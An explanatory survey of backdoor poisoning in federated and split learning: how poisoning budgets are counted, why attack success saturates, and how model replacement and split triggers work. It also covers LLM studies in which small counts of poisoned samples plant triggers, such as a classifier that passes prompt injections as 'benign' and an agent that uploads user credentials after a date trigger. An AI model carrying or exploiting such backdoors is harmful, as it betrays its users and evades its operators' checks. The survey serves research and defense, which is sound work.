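# Poisoning budgets and backdoor defenses in federated and split learning

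## Federated learning, backdoors and the ways to count a poisoning budget

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine learning model without pooling their data. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) with phones in mind. The text people type and the photos they take are useful for training keyboards and photo apps, but they are also private. Developers have since applied the method to healthcare, finance and networks of connected devices.

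Federated learning keeps each participant's data private from the server, so the server cannot check what a participant trained on. A participant who trains on doctored examples can plant a hidden behavior, called a backdoor, in the shared model. It is hard to say how much doctored data this takes, because researchers measure the amount in several incompatible ways.

### How the parties train together

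The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. One round goes as follows.

1. The server draws a random subset $S_t$ of the participating devices or organizations, the clients, and sends them the current model parameters $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ samples. It works through them in small batches, adjusts the parameters after each batch, and usually makes several passes. It ends with parameters $w^k$.
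3. The client returns its result. The difference $u_k = w^k - w_t$ is its update.
4. The server adds a weighted average of the updates to the old model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} a_k u_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}$$

The server then draws a new subset for the next round. If a round has ten clients of equal size, each $a_k$ is 0.1.

Federated averaging depends on all clients in a round starting from the same parameters, $w_t$. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition models gave a bad result when they had started from different random parameters, but when both started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either model alone. A malicious client also starts from $w_t$, so its update combines with the others as readily as an honest client's does.

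The weights $a_k$ are also open to attack, because the server does not check the sample count $n_k$ that each client reports. If one of ten clients with 640 samples each reports 6,400, its weight rises from 10% to 53%. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), a backdoor defense, therefore gives all clients equal weight whatever size they report. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks and defenses, does the same, and reports that some published experiments use equal weights while others weight clients by reported size. A client can also multiply its update by a constant before sending it, which under plain averaging has the same effect as a larger weight.

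Plain averaging is also the aggregation rule that practitioners tend to have available. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen platforms from industry and universities. All fourteen support FedAvg, and only three include an aggregation rule designed to resist malicious updates.

Federated averaging suits clients that hold the same kind of record about different people, while vertical split learning is for organizations that hold different facts about the same people. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that wants to predict risk with help from a healthcare center and a maker of wearable devices. The insurer holds the labels (the outcomes to predict) and the last part of the model, called the top model. Each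 partner holds its own features and a private first part of the model, called a bottom model. For each training sample, they all look up the same person. Each partner runs its features through its bottom model and sends the output, a vector called an embedding, to the insurer. The insurer joins the embeddings end to end, feeds them to the top model, compares the prediction with the label and corrects the top model. It then sends each partner a gradient, which shows how a change in that partner's embedding would have changed the error, and the partner uses it to correct its bottom model. Features and labels never leave their owners. Prediction also requires embeddings from every partner, so a malicious partner can tamper with its own both during training and afterwards.

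### What a backdoor is and how to measure one

A model with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In a classifier, that answer is called the target class. Some triggers are artificial, such as a white square pasted into the corner of an image. Others occur naturally in the data, such as the green cars mentioned in *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The attacker typically plants the backdoor by adding the trigger to some training samples, changing their labels to the target class and training on them alongside clean samples. An attacker with full control of a client can also alter the training procedure or the finished update.

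Two measurements describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the fraction of test inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 from each of ten classes. If the model gets 9,200 right, its clean accuracy is 92%.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a systematization of research on backdoors that several attackers plant together, define it in these terms:

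$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(x \oplus g) = y^* \mid y \neq y^*\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x \oplus g$ is the input $x$ with the trigger $g$ applied, $y$ is the true class and $y^*$ is the target class. In the example, the tester excludes the 1,000 images of the target class and puts the trigger on the other 9,000. If the model assigns 7,650 of those to the target class, the ASR is 85%.

Attack success rate (ASR) should be measured only on images from outside the target class, because including the target class can greatly inflate it. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them from the target class. A model with no backdoor might classify 950 of those 1,000 correctly and mislabel 50 images from other classes as the target. Its ASR would be 10% over all 10,000 images but 0.6% over the 9,000 from other classes.

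Papers use different names for attack success rate (ASR). The survey *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (Wan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) treats "backdoor accuracy rate" and "backdoor task accuracy" as equivalents of ASR, and uses "main task accuracy rate" for performance on the model's intended task. Many papers report ASR only after the last round, but Chen and colleagues average it over the last tenth of the rounds because it can swing widely from one round to the next. They also report an attack on Purchase100, a dataset of tabular records, in which clean accuracy collapsed at the same setting where ASR was high. An operator would notice that collapse, so ASR without clean accuracy is a poor measure of the threat.

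### One phrase, several quantities

Papers on these attacks usually state a "poisoning rate", a "poison ratio" or something similar. The trouble lies in the denominator.

In *FLAME*, Nguyen and colleagues carefully distinguish two rates. Their Poisoned Data Rate is the local poisoning rate, the fraction of one malicious client's training samples that the attacker has poisoned. Their Poisoned Model Rate is the malicious client share, the fraction of all clients that the attacker controls. The survey by Wan and colleagues also uses the term Poisoned Data Rate, but its formula divides the number of poisoned samples by the size of the client's benign dataset. Taken literally, that formula gives a rate of 45% for a client with 20 poisoned and 44 clean samples, while the *FLAME* definition gives 31%.

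In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, "poison ratio" appears to mean the share of clients that are malicious, which they keep between 1% and 10% as a realistic range. Fenaux and colleagues give no rate and instead count malicious clients, from one to eight out of 20. For split learning, Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SecureSplit*, define the poison rate as poisoned embeddings over all training embeddings, with 1% as the default. This corresponds to the global poisoned share, which is the fraction of all parties' training samples that are poisoned. A 1% rate in *SecureSplit* is therefore not comparable to a 1% ratio in Chen and colleagues' experiments, because the first is a share of samples and the second appears to be a share of clients.

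The local and global figures are easy to connect. If client $i$ holds $n_i$ samples and poisons a fraction $p_i$ of them, and $M$ is the set of malicious clients, then

$$\text{global poisoned share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} p_i n_i}{\sum_{i} n_i}$$

When all clients hold the same amount of data and all malicious clients poison at the same rate, the poisoned share of the total training data equals the malicious share of clients times the local poisoning rate.

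The global share of poisoned samples is a convenient common measure, but it does not determine ASR on its own. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) separately varied the share of clients affected and the share of samples poisoned at each. In their setting, ten honest clients fine-tune a language model to answer questions, and some of them unknowingly hold poisoned samples. With 10% of the samples poisoned at each affected client, ASR rose from under 1% to over 60% as the affected clients went from 10% to 40% of the total. With only 2% poisoned at every client, ASR passed 70%. If the clients hold equal amounts of data, the global shares in those three cases are 1%, 4% and 2%. A 2% share spread across all ten clients therefore did about as well as a 4% share concentrated in four, so a poisoning budget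 has to specify how the attacker distributes the poisoned samples.

None of these fractions measures how often the attacker's updates reach the server. A client affects the model only in rounds for which the server selects it, so the relevant count is realized participation, the number of malicious updates that enter the average in each round. Dao and colleagues found that experiments differ widely in this respect. In single-shot attacks, a malicious client takes part once and scales up its update. In other attacks, one takes part at regular intervals, or all of them take part continuously for a stretch of training. They also found that some studies give all malicious clients the same dataset and others do not, which changes the overall amount of poison without changing any client's local rate.

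Guaranteed participation is a generous assumption. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker who wants at least four malicious clients among ten drawn from 100, with 99% probability, must control 71 of the 100. (Their figure fits draws with replacement. If the server draws ten different clients, 69 are enough, which hardly helps the attacker.)

The last quantity is the update weight, the factor $a_k$ that multiplies a malicious update in the average. It depends on the number of clients in the round and on the server's rule, and it can be far larger than the malicious client share.

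### A worked conversion

In this example, 100 clients hold 640 training samples each, and the attacker controls four of them. Each of these puts the trigger on 20 samples in every batch of 64. The server draws ten clients per round and weights them equally. Lian and colleagues used nearly this setup in their handwritten-digit experiments, but their clients held unequal amounts of data.

The local poisoning rate is 20/64, or about 31%, so each malicious client has 200 poisoned samples. Malicious clients make up 4% of all clients, so the global poisoned share is 4% of 31.25%, or 1.25% (800 of 64,000 samples). The expected number of malicious updates per round is 10 × 4/100 = 0.4. The same attack can therefore be correctly reported as 31%, 4% or 1.25% poisoning.

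The server draws an average of 0.4 malicious clients per round, with none in 65% of rounds, exactly one in 30%, and two or more in about 5%. When it draws one, that client's update makes up 10% of the round's average, although the attacker holds only 4% of the clients. Over 200 rounds the attacker can expect 80 malicious updates, with a standard deviation of about 8. Over 20 rounds the expectation is 8 and the standard deviation 2.6, so the strength of a short attack depends a good deal on luck.

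Treating all clients' datasets as equal in size is a simplification. If the four malicious clients held 8% of all the data, the global share of poisoned data would double to 2.5% at the same local poisoning rate. The clients' weight in the average would stay the same under equal weighting but grow under the original size-based formula.

### A budget in five parts

No single percentage captures all this, so Lian and colleagues define the attacker's budget as a list of five quantities, $\mathcal{B} = (|\mathcal{M}|, U, P, \Omega, Q)$. Here $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of malicious clients, $U$ is the number of malicious updates they submit to aggregation, $P$ is the number of poisoned samples behind those updates, $\Omega$ is the total weight of the updates in the averages, and $Q$ is the total number of trigger pixels they carry.

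The table applies the list to the worked example over 200 rounds, with a 16-pixel trigger and each poisoned sample counted once per update. It adds two variants, one with a lone attacker and one with four attackers whom the experimenter places in every round.

| | One attacker, random draws | Four attackers, random draws | Four attackers, in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global poisoned share | 0.31% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
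| Malicious clients | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Malicious updates (expected) | 20 | 80 | 800 |
| Poisoned samples behind them | 4,000 | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| Total weight | 2 | 8 | 80 |
| Trigger pixels | 64,000 | 256,000 | 2,560,000 |

Forcing the four attackers into every round does not change the local rate, the client share or the global share, but it multiplies the rest of the budget by ten and gives the attackers 40% of every average. Two papers can therefore report the same poisoning rates even though ten times as much poisoning reaches the model in one attack as in the other.

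The list also lets us define a fair comparison precisely. Two attacks are update-matched if $U$, $P$ and $\Omega$ agree, and pixel-matched if $U$ and $Q$ agree. Suppose four clients each use a different quarter of the trigger on the same samples as before. The updates, samples and weight stay the same, but the attack uses only a quarter of the pixels, so it is update-matched with the original but not pixel-matched. Lian and colleagues needed this distinction to separate the benefit of splitting a trigger from the benefit of extra attackers. The list leaves out some settings an attacker can adjust, such as the number of passes a malicious client makes over its poisoned data.

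Separating these quantities lets us ask which ones drive an attack's success and which ones a defense can resist, and the answers may differ. A server that inspects updates cannot see the local poisoning rate, only its effect on an update. A rule that relies on an honest majority depends on which clients the server samples in that round.

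## Why attack success rises with poison and then levels off

A poisoning budget is simplest to study in one model trained on one dataset, with no clients and no averaging. In most such experiments, the attack success rate (ASR) stays near zero for the first few poisoned samples, climbs steeply over a fairly narrow range as the attacker adds more, and then flattens, often close to 100%.

### Why each further sample adds less

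A trigger, such as a white square or a fixed phrase, is unusually easy to learn because it looks the same in every poisoned sample and every training sample that contains it has the target label. The features that separate cats from dogs, by contrast, vary from picture to picture. The attacker has usually changed the labels of the poisoned samples too, so their ordinary content points to a different class, and the model can mainly use the trigger to predict the target label.

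How hard a triggered sample pushes on the model depends on how badly the model still fits it. A classifier gives each class $j$ a score $z_j$ and converts the scores into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $L = -\ln p_{y^*}$ for a triggered sample with target class $y^*$. Its derivative with respect to the target's score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*} - 1$$

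Training moves against the gradient, so the sample pushes the target's score up in proportion to $1 - p_{y^*}$.

| Predicted probability of the target class | Loss | Upward push on the target's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A poisoned sample pushes the model less as the model's predicted probability for the attacker's target label rises. A sample at 0.1 pushes 90 times as hard as one at 0.99, and ten samples at 0.99 together push as hard as one at 0.9. Because all the poisoned samples share the trigger, learning some of them raises the predicted probability on the rest, so their influence on training fades at about the same time. Poison added after that mostly repeats what the model already predicts.

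The slow start has a different cause. ASR counts an input only when the target's score exceeds all the others. If "cat" has the highest score on a picture and leads the target by 5, a trigger that adds 4 to the target's score does not change ASR, while one that adds 6 changes the prediction to the target. The lead varies between inputs, so ASR rises as the trigger's contribution grows and exceeds the lead on more of them.

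The same gradient explains a result on clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to samples that already belong to the target class, without changing their labels. If the model already gives such a sample a probability of 0.95, the sample's gradient has a magnitude of only 0.05, and the model learns little about the trigger. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) first trained a stand-in model, then poisoned the target-class texts to which it gave the lowest probability of belonging to that class. At a poisoning rate of 2%, this raised the average ASR across 48 combinations of model, dataset and attack to 68%, from 42% when texts were chosen at random.

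### Measured curves

Kirci and Gursoy also varied the poisoning rate, using seven values from 0.5% to 10% of the training set. Their trigger was a writing style, which they added by having a program rewrite the chosen texts in Biblical English. On IMDB, a set of long movie reviews, ASR was already close to 100% at 1% or 2% poison. On SST2 (single sentences from reviews) and HateSpeech (short online comments), ASR began to level off only above 5% poison, and on HateSpeech it reached only 60% at 10% poison. Clean accuracy stayed around 90% on all three datasets.

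A plateau at 60% shows that a model can fit the poisoned samples without learning a reliable backdoor. A likely reason is that the attack was clean-label, so the training loss can fall to almost zero without the trigger having to outweigh strong evidence for another class, as it must at test time. A writing style is also a vaguer trigger than a fixed phrase.

In other experiments, ASR levels off at much lower poison rates. *CIS-BA* (2025), which attacks an object detector with the trigger "person holding an umbrella overhead", reports that ASR stops rising once poison exceeds 0.9% of the data. Some experiments show no rise at all. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) trained simple classifiers on small images of digits and clothing, and ASR was between 97% and 100% at every rate tested, including 5%. If ASR has already leveled off at the lowest rate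 a study tests, the results can easily suggest that the budget does not matter.

The steep rise in attack success is clearest in Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026). A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the original language model stays frozen. Lelle trained adapters to label prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to smuggle instructions into a model's input. Lelle added a chosen number of poisoned examples to 546 clean training examples. Each poisoned example was an injection that began with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and had the label "benign".

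| Poisoned examples added | ASR, 1.5-billion-parameter model | ASR, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

(The entries for 15 and 20 examples on the smaller model, and for 5, 10 and 15 on the larger one, are averages of three runs. The others are single runs.)

On the smaller model, almost the whole rise happens between 15 and 25 poisoned examples, or roughly 3% to 4% of the training set. Results in that range depend heavily on chance. With 22 examples, the average ASR was 69%, lower than with 21, and the standard deviation across runs was 22 percentage points. With 23, the average was 92% and the standard deviation only 2 points. The rise comes at lower counts on the 7-billion-parameter model, where 15 examples were enough for a reliable backdoor, while the smaller model needed 23. Lelle attributes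 this difference to the larger model's greater capacity. An experiment on adapter size is consistent with this explanation. With 25 poisoned examples, adapters with half as many trainable weights averaged only 53% ASR, although they did the legitimate task equally well. Clean accuracy did not reveal the backdoor in any of these experiments, and on the smaller model it stayed between 94% and 97%.

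More poison also made the backdoor respond more often to variations on the training phrase. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact phrase triggered it 53% of the time and citations of other RFC documents 26% of the time. With 25, the rates were 100% and 92%.

### Fraction or count

All these curves can be plotted against the percentage of poisoned samples or their number, and the choice affects how vulnerable each dataset looks. In Kirci and Gursoy's text experiments, attack success levels off at a similar number of poisoned texts on all three datasets, roughly 225 to 450 on IMDB, 350 on SST2 and 385 on HateSpeech. In percentages, IMDB levels off at 1% to 2% and the other two at about 5%. This makes IMDB look several times more vulnerable, but the percentages differ because IMDB has 22,500 training texts, while SST2 has 6,920 and HateSpeech 7,703.

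Whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data or a fixed number of documents matters most for large language models, whose training sets grow with the size of the model. Larger models are harder to poison if the attacker needs a fixed percentage, but not if a fixed number is enough. In that case, a bigger training set also offers more places to insert the documents.

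*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Models of every size were trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a standard ratio, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. A poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger string and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

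Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Earlier work on poisoning pretraining assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Fine-tuning gave the same picture. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch into German after a trigger, ASR passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the training set had 1,000 samples in total or 100,000. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that they trained to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, they fitted the equation

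$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the training set and $\beta$ the number of poisoned samples. Solving it for an ASR of 80% gives about 30 poisoned samples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. The equation also has the leveling-off built in, because each additional sample removes 14% of the remaining gap (measured in logarithms) between ASR and its ceiling. The authors caution that other formulas would fit their data about as well, so it is best to read it as a summary of the measurements and not as a law.

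A hundredfold increase in clean data has little effect because clean samples do not contain the trigger, so their gradients barely change what the model has learned about it. They do erode it slowly. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the beginning of fine-tuning, enough clean samples afterwards reduced ASR to nearly zero. The near-constant number of poisoned samples therefore depends on spreading the poison through the training run.

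Attack success also depends on how training length is set, which explains part of the disagreement over whether the fraction or the count of poisoned samples matters. If training makes a fixed number of passes over the data, each poisoned sample is used that many times regardless of how much clean data there is, so the count matters. If training runs for a fixed number of batches, poisoned samples appear in proportion to their fraction of the data. Lelle's adapters trained for 200 batches of 16, or 3,200 samples, so each of the 23 poisoned examples appeared five or six times. If the clean set had been ten times as large, only about 13 of the 23 would have appeared.

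Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, varied the two quantities separately on a harder behavior. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model that carries out software tasks by issuing commands. When the system date was in 2026, the poisoned examples added a second command that uploaded the user's credentials. Across 161 training runs, the number of poisoned examples ranged from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if ASR reached 90%.

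No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poison made up nearly half of the training set. Installation became common from about 1,000. This floor is strong evidence that success doesn't depend on the poisoned fraction alone. The paper also reports no steady trend in installation when runs are grouped by fraction, but the evidence for this is weaker. The share of successful runs rises from 0 of 18 in the lowest group to 4 of 4 in the highest, with one dip in the middle (22 of 48, then 6 of 17) that chance could easily produce. Fraction and count rise together in much of the design, so we would expect some trend by fraction whether or not fraction itself matters.

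Using enough poisoned examples did not guarantee that the attack would succeed. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, so the person training the model could not have used the loss to tell which attacks had failed.

In these experiments, the number of poisoned samples needed for a given model, behavior and training procedure grows very little as clean data grows. That number varies widely across procedures and behaviors, so the experiments don't support a general claim that 250 documents suffice. Flipping a label took about 23 examples, switching language took 50 to 90, and adding a hidden command took around 1,000. Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, lowered the requirement for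 GPT-3.5 Turbo from 90 samples to 20.

### When one sample is enough

No minimum number of poisoned samples above one applies to every backdoor attack. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that a single poisoned sample can install a backdoor even if the attacker has seen none of the clean data. Earlier proofs required either a large amount of poison or an attacker who knew the whole training set.

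The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which computes a score $f^T x$ for input $x$ and answers $+1$ if the score is at least zero and $-1$ otherwise. Training minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max(0,\; 1 - y_i f^T x_i)$$

so it penalizes every sample whose score does not reach 1 on the correct side. The constant $C$ sets how much these errors count. The solution has the form $f = C \sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i$, where each $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 for any sample that still falls short.

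The attacker picks a random direction and places one sample $x_p$ on it, at distance $r$ from the origin, with the label $+1$. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to everything else. With high probability, the cosine of the angle between $x_p$ and each of the $n$ clean samples is below some small number $\tau$. Suppose that no clean sample is longer than $R$, and that training has left the poisoned sample short of a score of 1. Then its $\lambda$ equals 1, and

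$$f^T x_p \;\ge\; C\,(r^2 - n \tau R r)$$

If $r$ is large enough to make the right-hand side exceed 1, this contradicts the supposition, so the poisoned sample must score at least 1. Solving for $r$ gives the condition in the theorem:

$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right)$$

To use the backdoor, the attacker adds $B x_p$ to an input, where $B$ is the largest absolute score that the classifier gives to clean inputs. The new score is at least $-B + B = 0$, so the classifier outputs $+1$.

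The theorem requires only one poisoned sample, but the sample's required length rises in proportion to $n$. The poison therefore still scales with the training set, much as it would if the attack needed a fixed fraction of the data. For 1,000 images of 784 pixels, a limit of $\tau = 0.15$ holds with a probability of about 97%, and the condition then requires a poisoned sample roughly 150 times as long as the longest clean one. Any check on input range would catch that. However, the bound is a worst case, and much shorter samples worked in experiments on seven datasets. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, the poisoned sample was no longer than the longest clean image, though the patch at test time was about four times that length.

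For neural networks, the proof needs more assumptions. The network must use ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) and have no bias terms. Its layers must be very wide, and training must move the weights only a little from their random starting values. The attacker must know the size of the training set, the bounds on inputs and outputs, and how fast the network's output can change near the poisoned sample. Peinemann and colleagues also bound the damage to the model's ordinary performance. This damage is slight because one sample among $n$ hardly changes the data. They leave open whether a defender could detect the poisoned sample.

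### When there is too much poison

An attacker can add only so much poison, because a backdoor is useful only if the model behaves normally without the trigger. The model learns to do this from clean samples, which are the only ones that penalize the backdoor behavior when the trigger is absent.

Pallakonda and colleagues found that the limit on poisoned examples is about the number of benign ones. When poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. Among models with an installed backdoor, the median model uploaded credentials on 94% of ordinary prompts when trained on 795 benign examples, 13% with 1,591 and 0.5% with 1,988. A model that leaks credentials on most requests will not stay in use for long, so for this behavior the attacker needs at least 750 poisoned examples,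 probably more, but not more than there are benign ones.

Extra poison can even weaken a model's link to the trigger. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyzes a linear model trained on squared error. It measures how strongly the learned weights align with the legitimate task and with the trigger. To leading order, a larger poisoned fraction always reduces alignment with the task. It can increase alignment with the trigger when the trigger is weak but reduce it when the trigger is strong.

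Poisoning an ordinary classifier at the rates attackers need tends to reduce its clean accuracy only slightly. The largest loss in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* was 3.3 percentage points, for one linear classifier with 20% of its data poisoned. The success of most of these attacks levels off well below 20% poisoning, so a drop in accuracy is unlikely to expose a careful attacker.

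### Why the counts do not transfer to federated learning

The experiments in which 250 poisoned documents were enough don't show that 250 anywhere in a federation would be enough. In those experiments, one set of parameters was trained on all the poison, and each training step started from where the previous one ended, which is not the case in federated learning.

In tests on a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, Souly and colleagues found that the model needed more poisoned samples to learn the backdoor when the samples were packed into fewer, denser batches. They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. Gradients for samples in the same batch are all computed from the same parameters, so no sample builds on what the model learns from the others.

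Malicious clients in one round are in a similar position because they all start from the same global model. Each can train its own copy to a probability of 0.99 on triggered samples, after which more local poison adds almost nothing to its update. The server then dilutes that update by averaging it with those of honest clients. The next global model may again give triggered samples a low probability, in which case samples that had become redundant on the client regain most of their gradient. Counting the poisoned samples in a single dataset does not account for this dilution or the regained gradient, which both depend on how often the server selects the attacker's clients and how much weight it gives them.

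The upper limit on the poisoning rate does not carry over directly to federated learning either. If a client poisoned nearly all of its data and trained a model on that data alone, the model might misbehave on every input. In a federation, honest clients contribute clean samples, which can keep the misbehavior tied to its trigger, so a local poisoning rate that would ruin a single model may still work for the attacker.

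## How clients, rounds and averaging turn local poison into a global backdoor

Averaging and later honest training can weaken a client's backdoor. How much of it survives usually depends more on how often malicious updates arrive and how much weight they carry in the average than on how heavily the client poisons its data.

### From one client's samples to the average

Zhao and colleagues, in their study of federated instruction tuning, describe the update of a client with some poisoned data as a mixture:

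$$u_k \approx (1-\lambda)\,u_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda\,u_k^{\text{bd}} + \epsilon_k$$

The first term improves the model on its legitimate task, the second teaches it the backdoor, and the third is noise. The factor $\lambda$ is the effective contribution of the poisoned samples. The server multiplies the whole update by the client's weight $a_k$. If several clients train on the same trigger and target, their backdoor terms point in similar directions and add up in the average.

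Take a single parameter that stands at 1.00 in the global model, and suppose the backdoor works once it reaches 1.50. A malicious client trains its copy to 1.50, so its update is +0.50. Nine honest clients each send +0.01. With equal weights, the new global value is

$$1.00 + 0.1 \times 0.50 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 1.059$$

The malicious client has moved the parameter a tenth of the way. More local poison would not help, because the client's own copy is already at 1.50.

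Multiplying the update before sending it does help. If the client sends +5.00 instead of +0.50, the new value is 1.00 + 0.50 + 0.009 = 1.509. In general, a client $m$ that wants the global model to become some model $x$ sends $(x - w_t)/a_m$, and the average becomes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + a_m \cdot \frac{x - w_t}{a_m} + \sum_{k \neq m} a_k u_k = x + \sum_{k \neq m} a_k u_k$$

Near the end of training, the honest updates are small, so the new global model is almost exactly $x$. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues introduced this technique, called model replacement, in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020).

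Scaling the update has two drawbacks. With ten equal clients, the scaled update is ten times as long as the original, so a server that clips long updates will shrink it. If two attackers both scale by ten in the same round, the parameter overshoots the target and lands at about 2.01, so they have to take turns or split the factor between them.

### An illustrative model of dilution

Without scaling, the attacker has to build up the backdoor over many rounds while honest clients wear it down. The following model is only an illustration, with invented values. Let $b(t)$ measure how much of the backdoor the global model holds after round $t$, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Then

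$$b(t+1) = b(t) + s\,q\,(1 - b(t)) - d\,b(t)$$

Here $q$ is the malicious share of the updates in a round, $s$ is how strongly those updates implant the backdoor, and $d$ is the fraction of the backdoor that honest training erodes per round. The factor $1 - b(t)$ reflects the saturation seen in a single model, where a trigger the model has already learned produces little further learning.

The backdoor stops growing when the gain equals the loss, $s q (1 - b) = d b$. Solving for $b$ gives the steady state:

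$$b^* = \frac{sq}{sq + d}$$

The distance from the steady state shrinks to $1 - sq - d$ times its previous value each round. The results below use $s = 0.5$ and $d = 0.05$.

| Malicious share of updates | Steady state | Rounds to cover half the remaining distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.02 / 0.07 ≈ 0.29 | about 10 |
| 20% | 0.10 / 0.15 ≈ 0.67 | about 4 |
| 40% | 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80 | about 2 |

The steady state more than doubles between 4% and 20%, but rises by only 0.13 between 20% and 40%. Once the malicious updates stop, $b$ falls by 5% per round, so half of the backdoor is gone after 14 rounds and over 99% after 100.

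If the server draws clients at random, each draw is independent of the earlier ones, so the equation still gives the average of $b$ over many runs, with $q$ as the average share. Single runs vary around that average. The attack success rate (ASR) is a separate quantity and need not rise in proportion to $b$.

### Adding attackers and splitting the trigger

In the model, more attackers mean a larger $q$ and a stronger backdoor. For several years, though, researchers credited much of this gain to splitting the trigger among the attackers. *DBA* (2020), by Xie, Huang and colleagues, introduced this distributed backdoor attack. Four malicious clients each train on one piece of a trigger, and the attacker later shows the global model the complete trigger. The paper reported that this was more effective, more persistent and harder to detect than one attacker with the complete trigger. Many later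 attacks built on the idea, and defense papers adopted it as a standard test.

Lian and colleagues point out that the comparison changed two things at once, because the distributed attack split the trigger and also used four attackers instead of one. Xie and colleagues matched the number of trigger pixels but not the number of attackers. None of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed compared a split trigger with a complete trigger used by the same attackers.

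They therefore made that comparison in 875 training runs. The runs within each comparison shared the same clients, data and random draws. The 100 clients had uneven mixes of classes, and ten clients took part in each round with equal weight. The main experiment used two small networks on each of two simple image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and two larger networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, on the color photos of CIFAR-10. Each run started from a model that honest clients had already trained.

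The table lists the versions with up to four attackers. The last three columns show values relative to four attackers with the complete trigger. The total weight in the averages is proportional to the number of malicious updates.

| Version | Trigger on each poisoned sample | Malicious updates | Poisoned samples | Trigger pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker | complete | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
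| Four attackers | complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four attackers, split trigger | one of four pieces | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Four attackers, overlapping pieces | two of four pieces | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Four attackers, half the samples | complete | 1 | 1/2 | about 1/2 |
| Four attackers, a quarter of the samples | complete | 1 | 1/4 | about 1/4 |

Three further versions used 14 attackers. In the first, every attacker used the complete trigger. In the second, each attacker used a different subset of the trigger's pieces. In the third, every attacker used the complete trigger, but on half as many samples.

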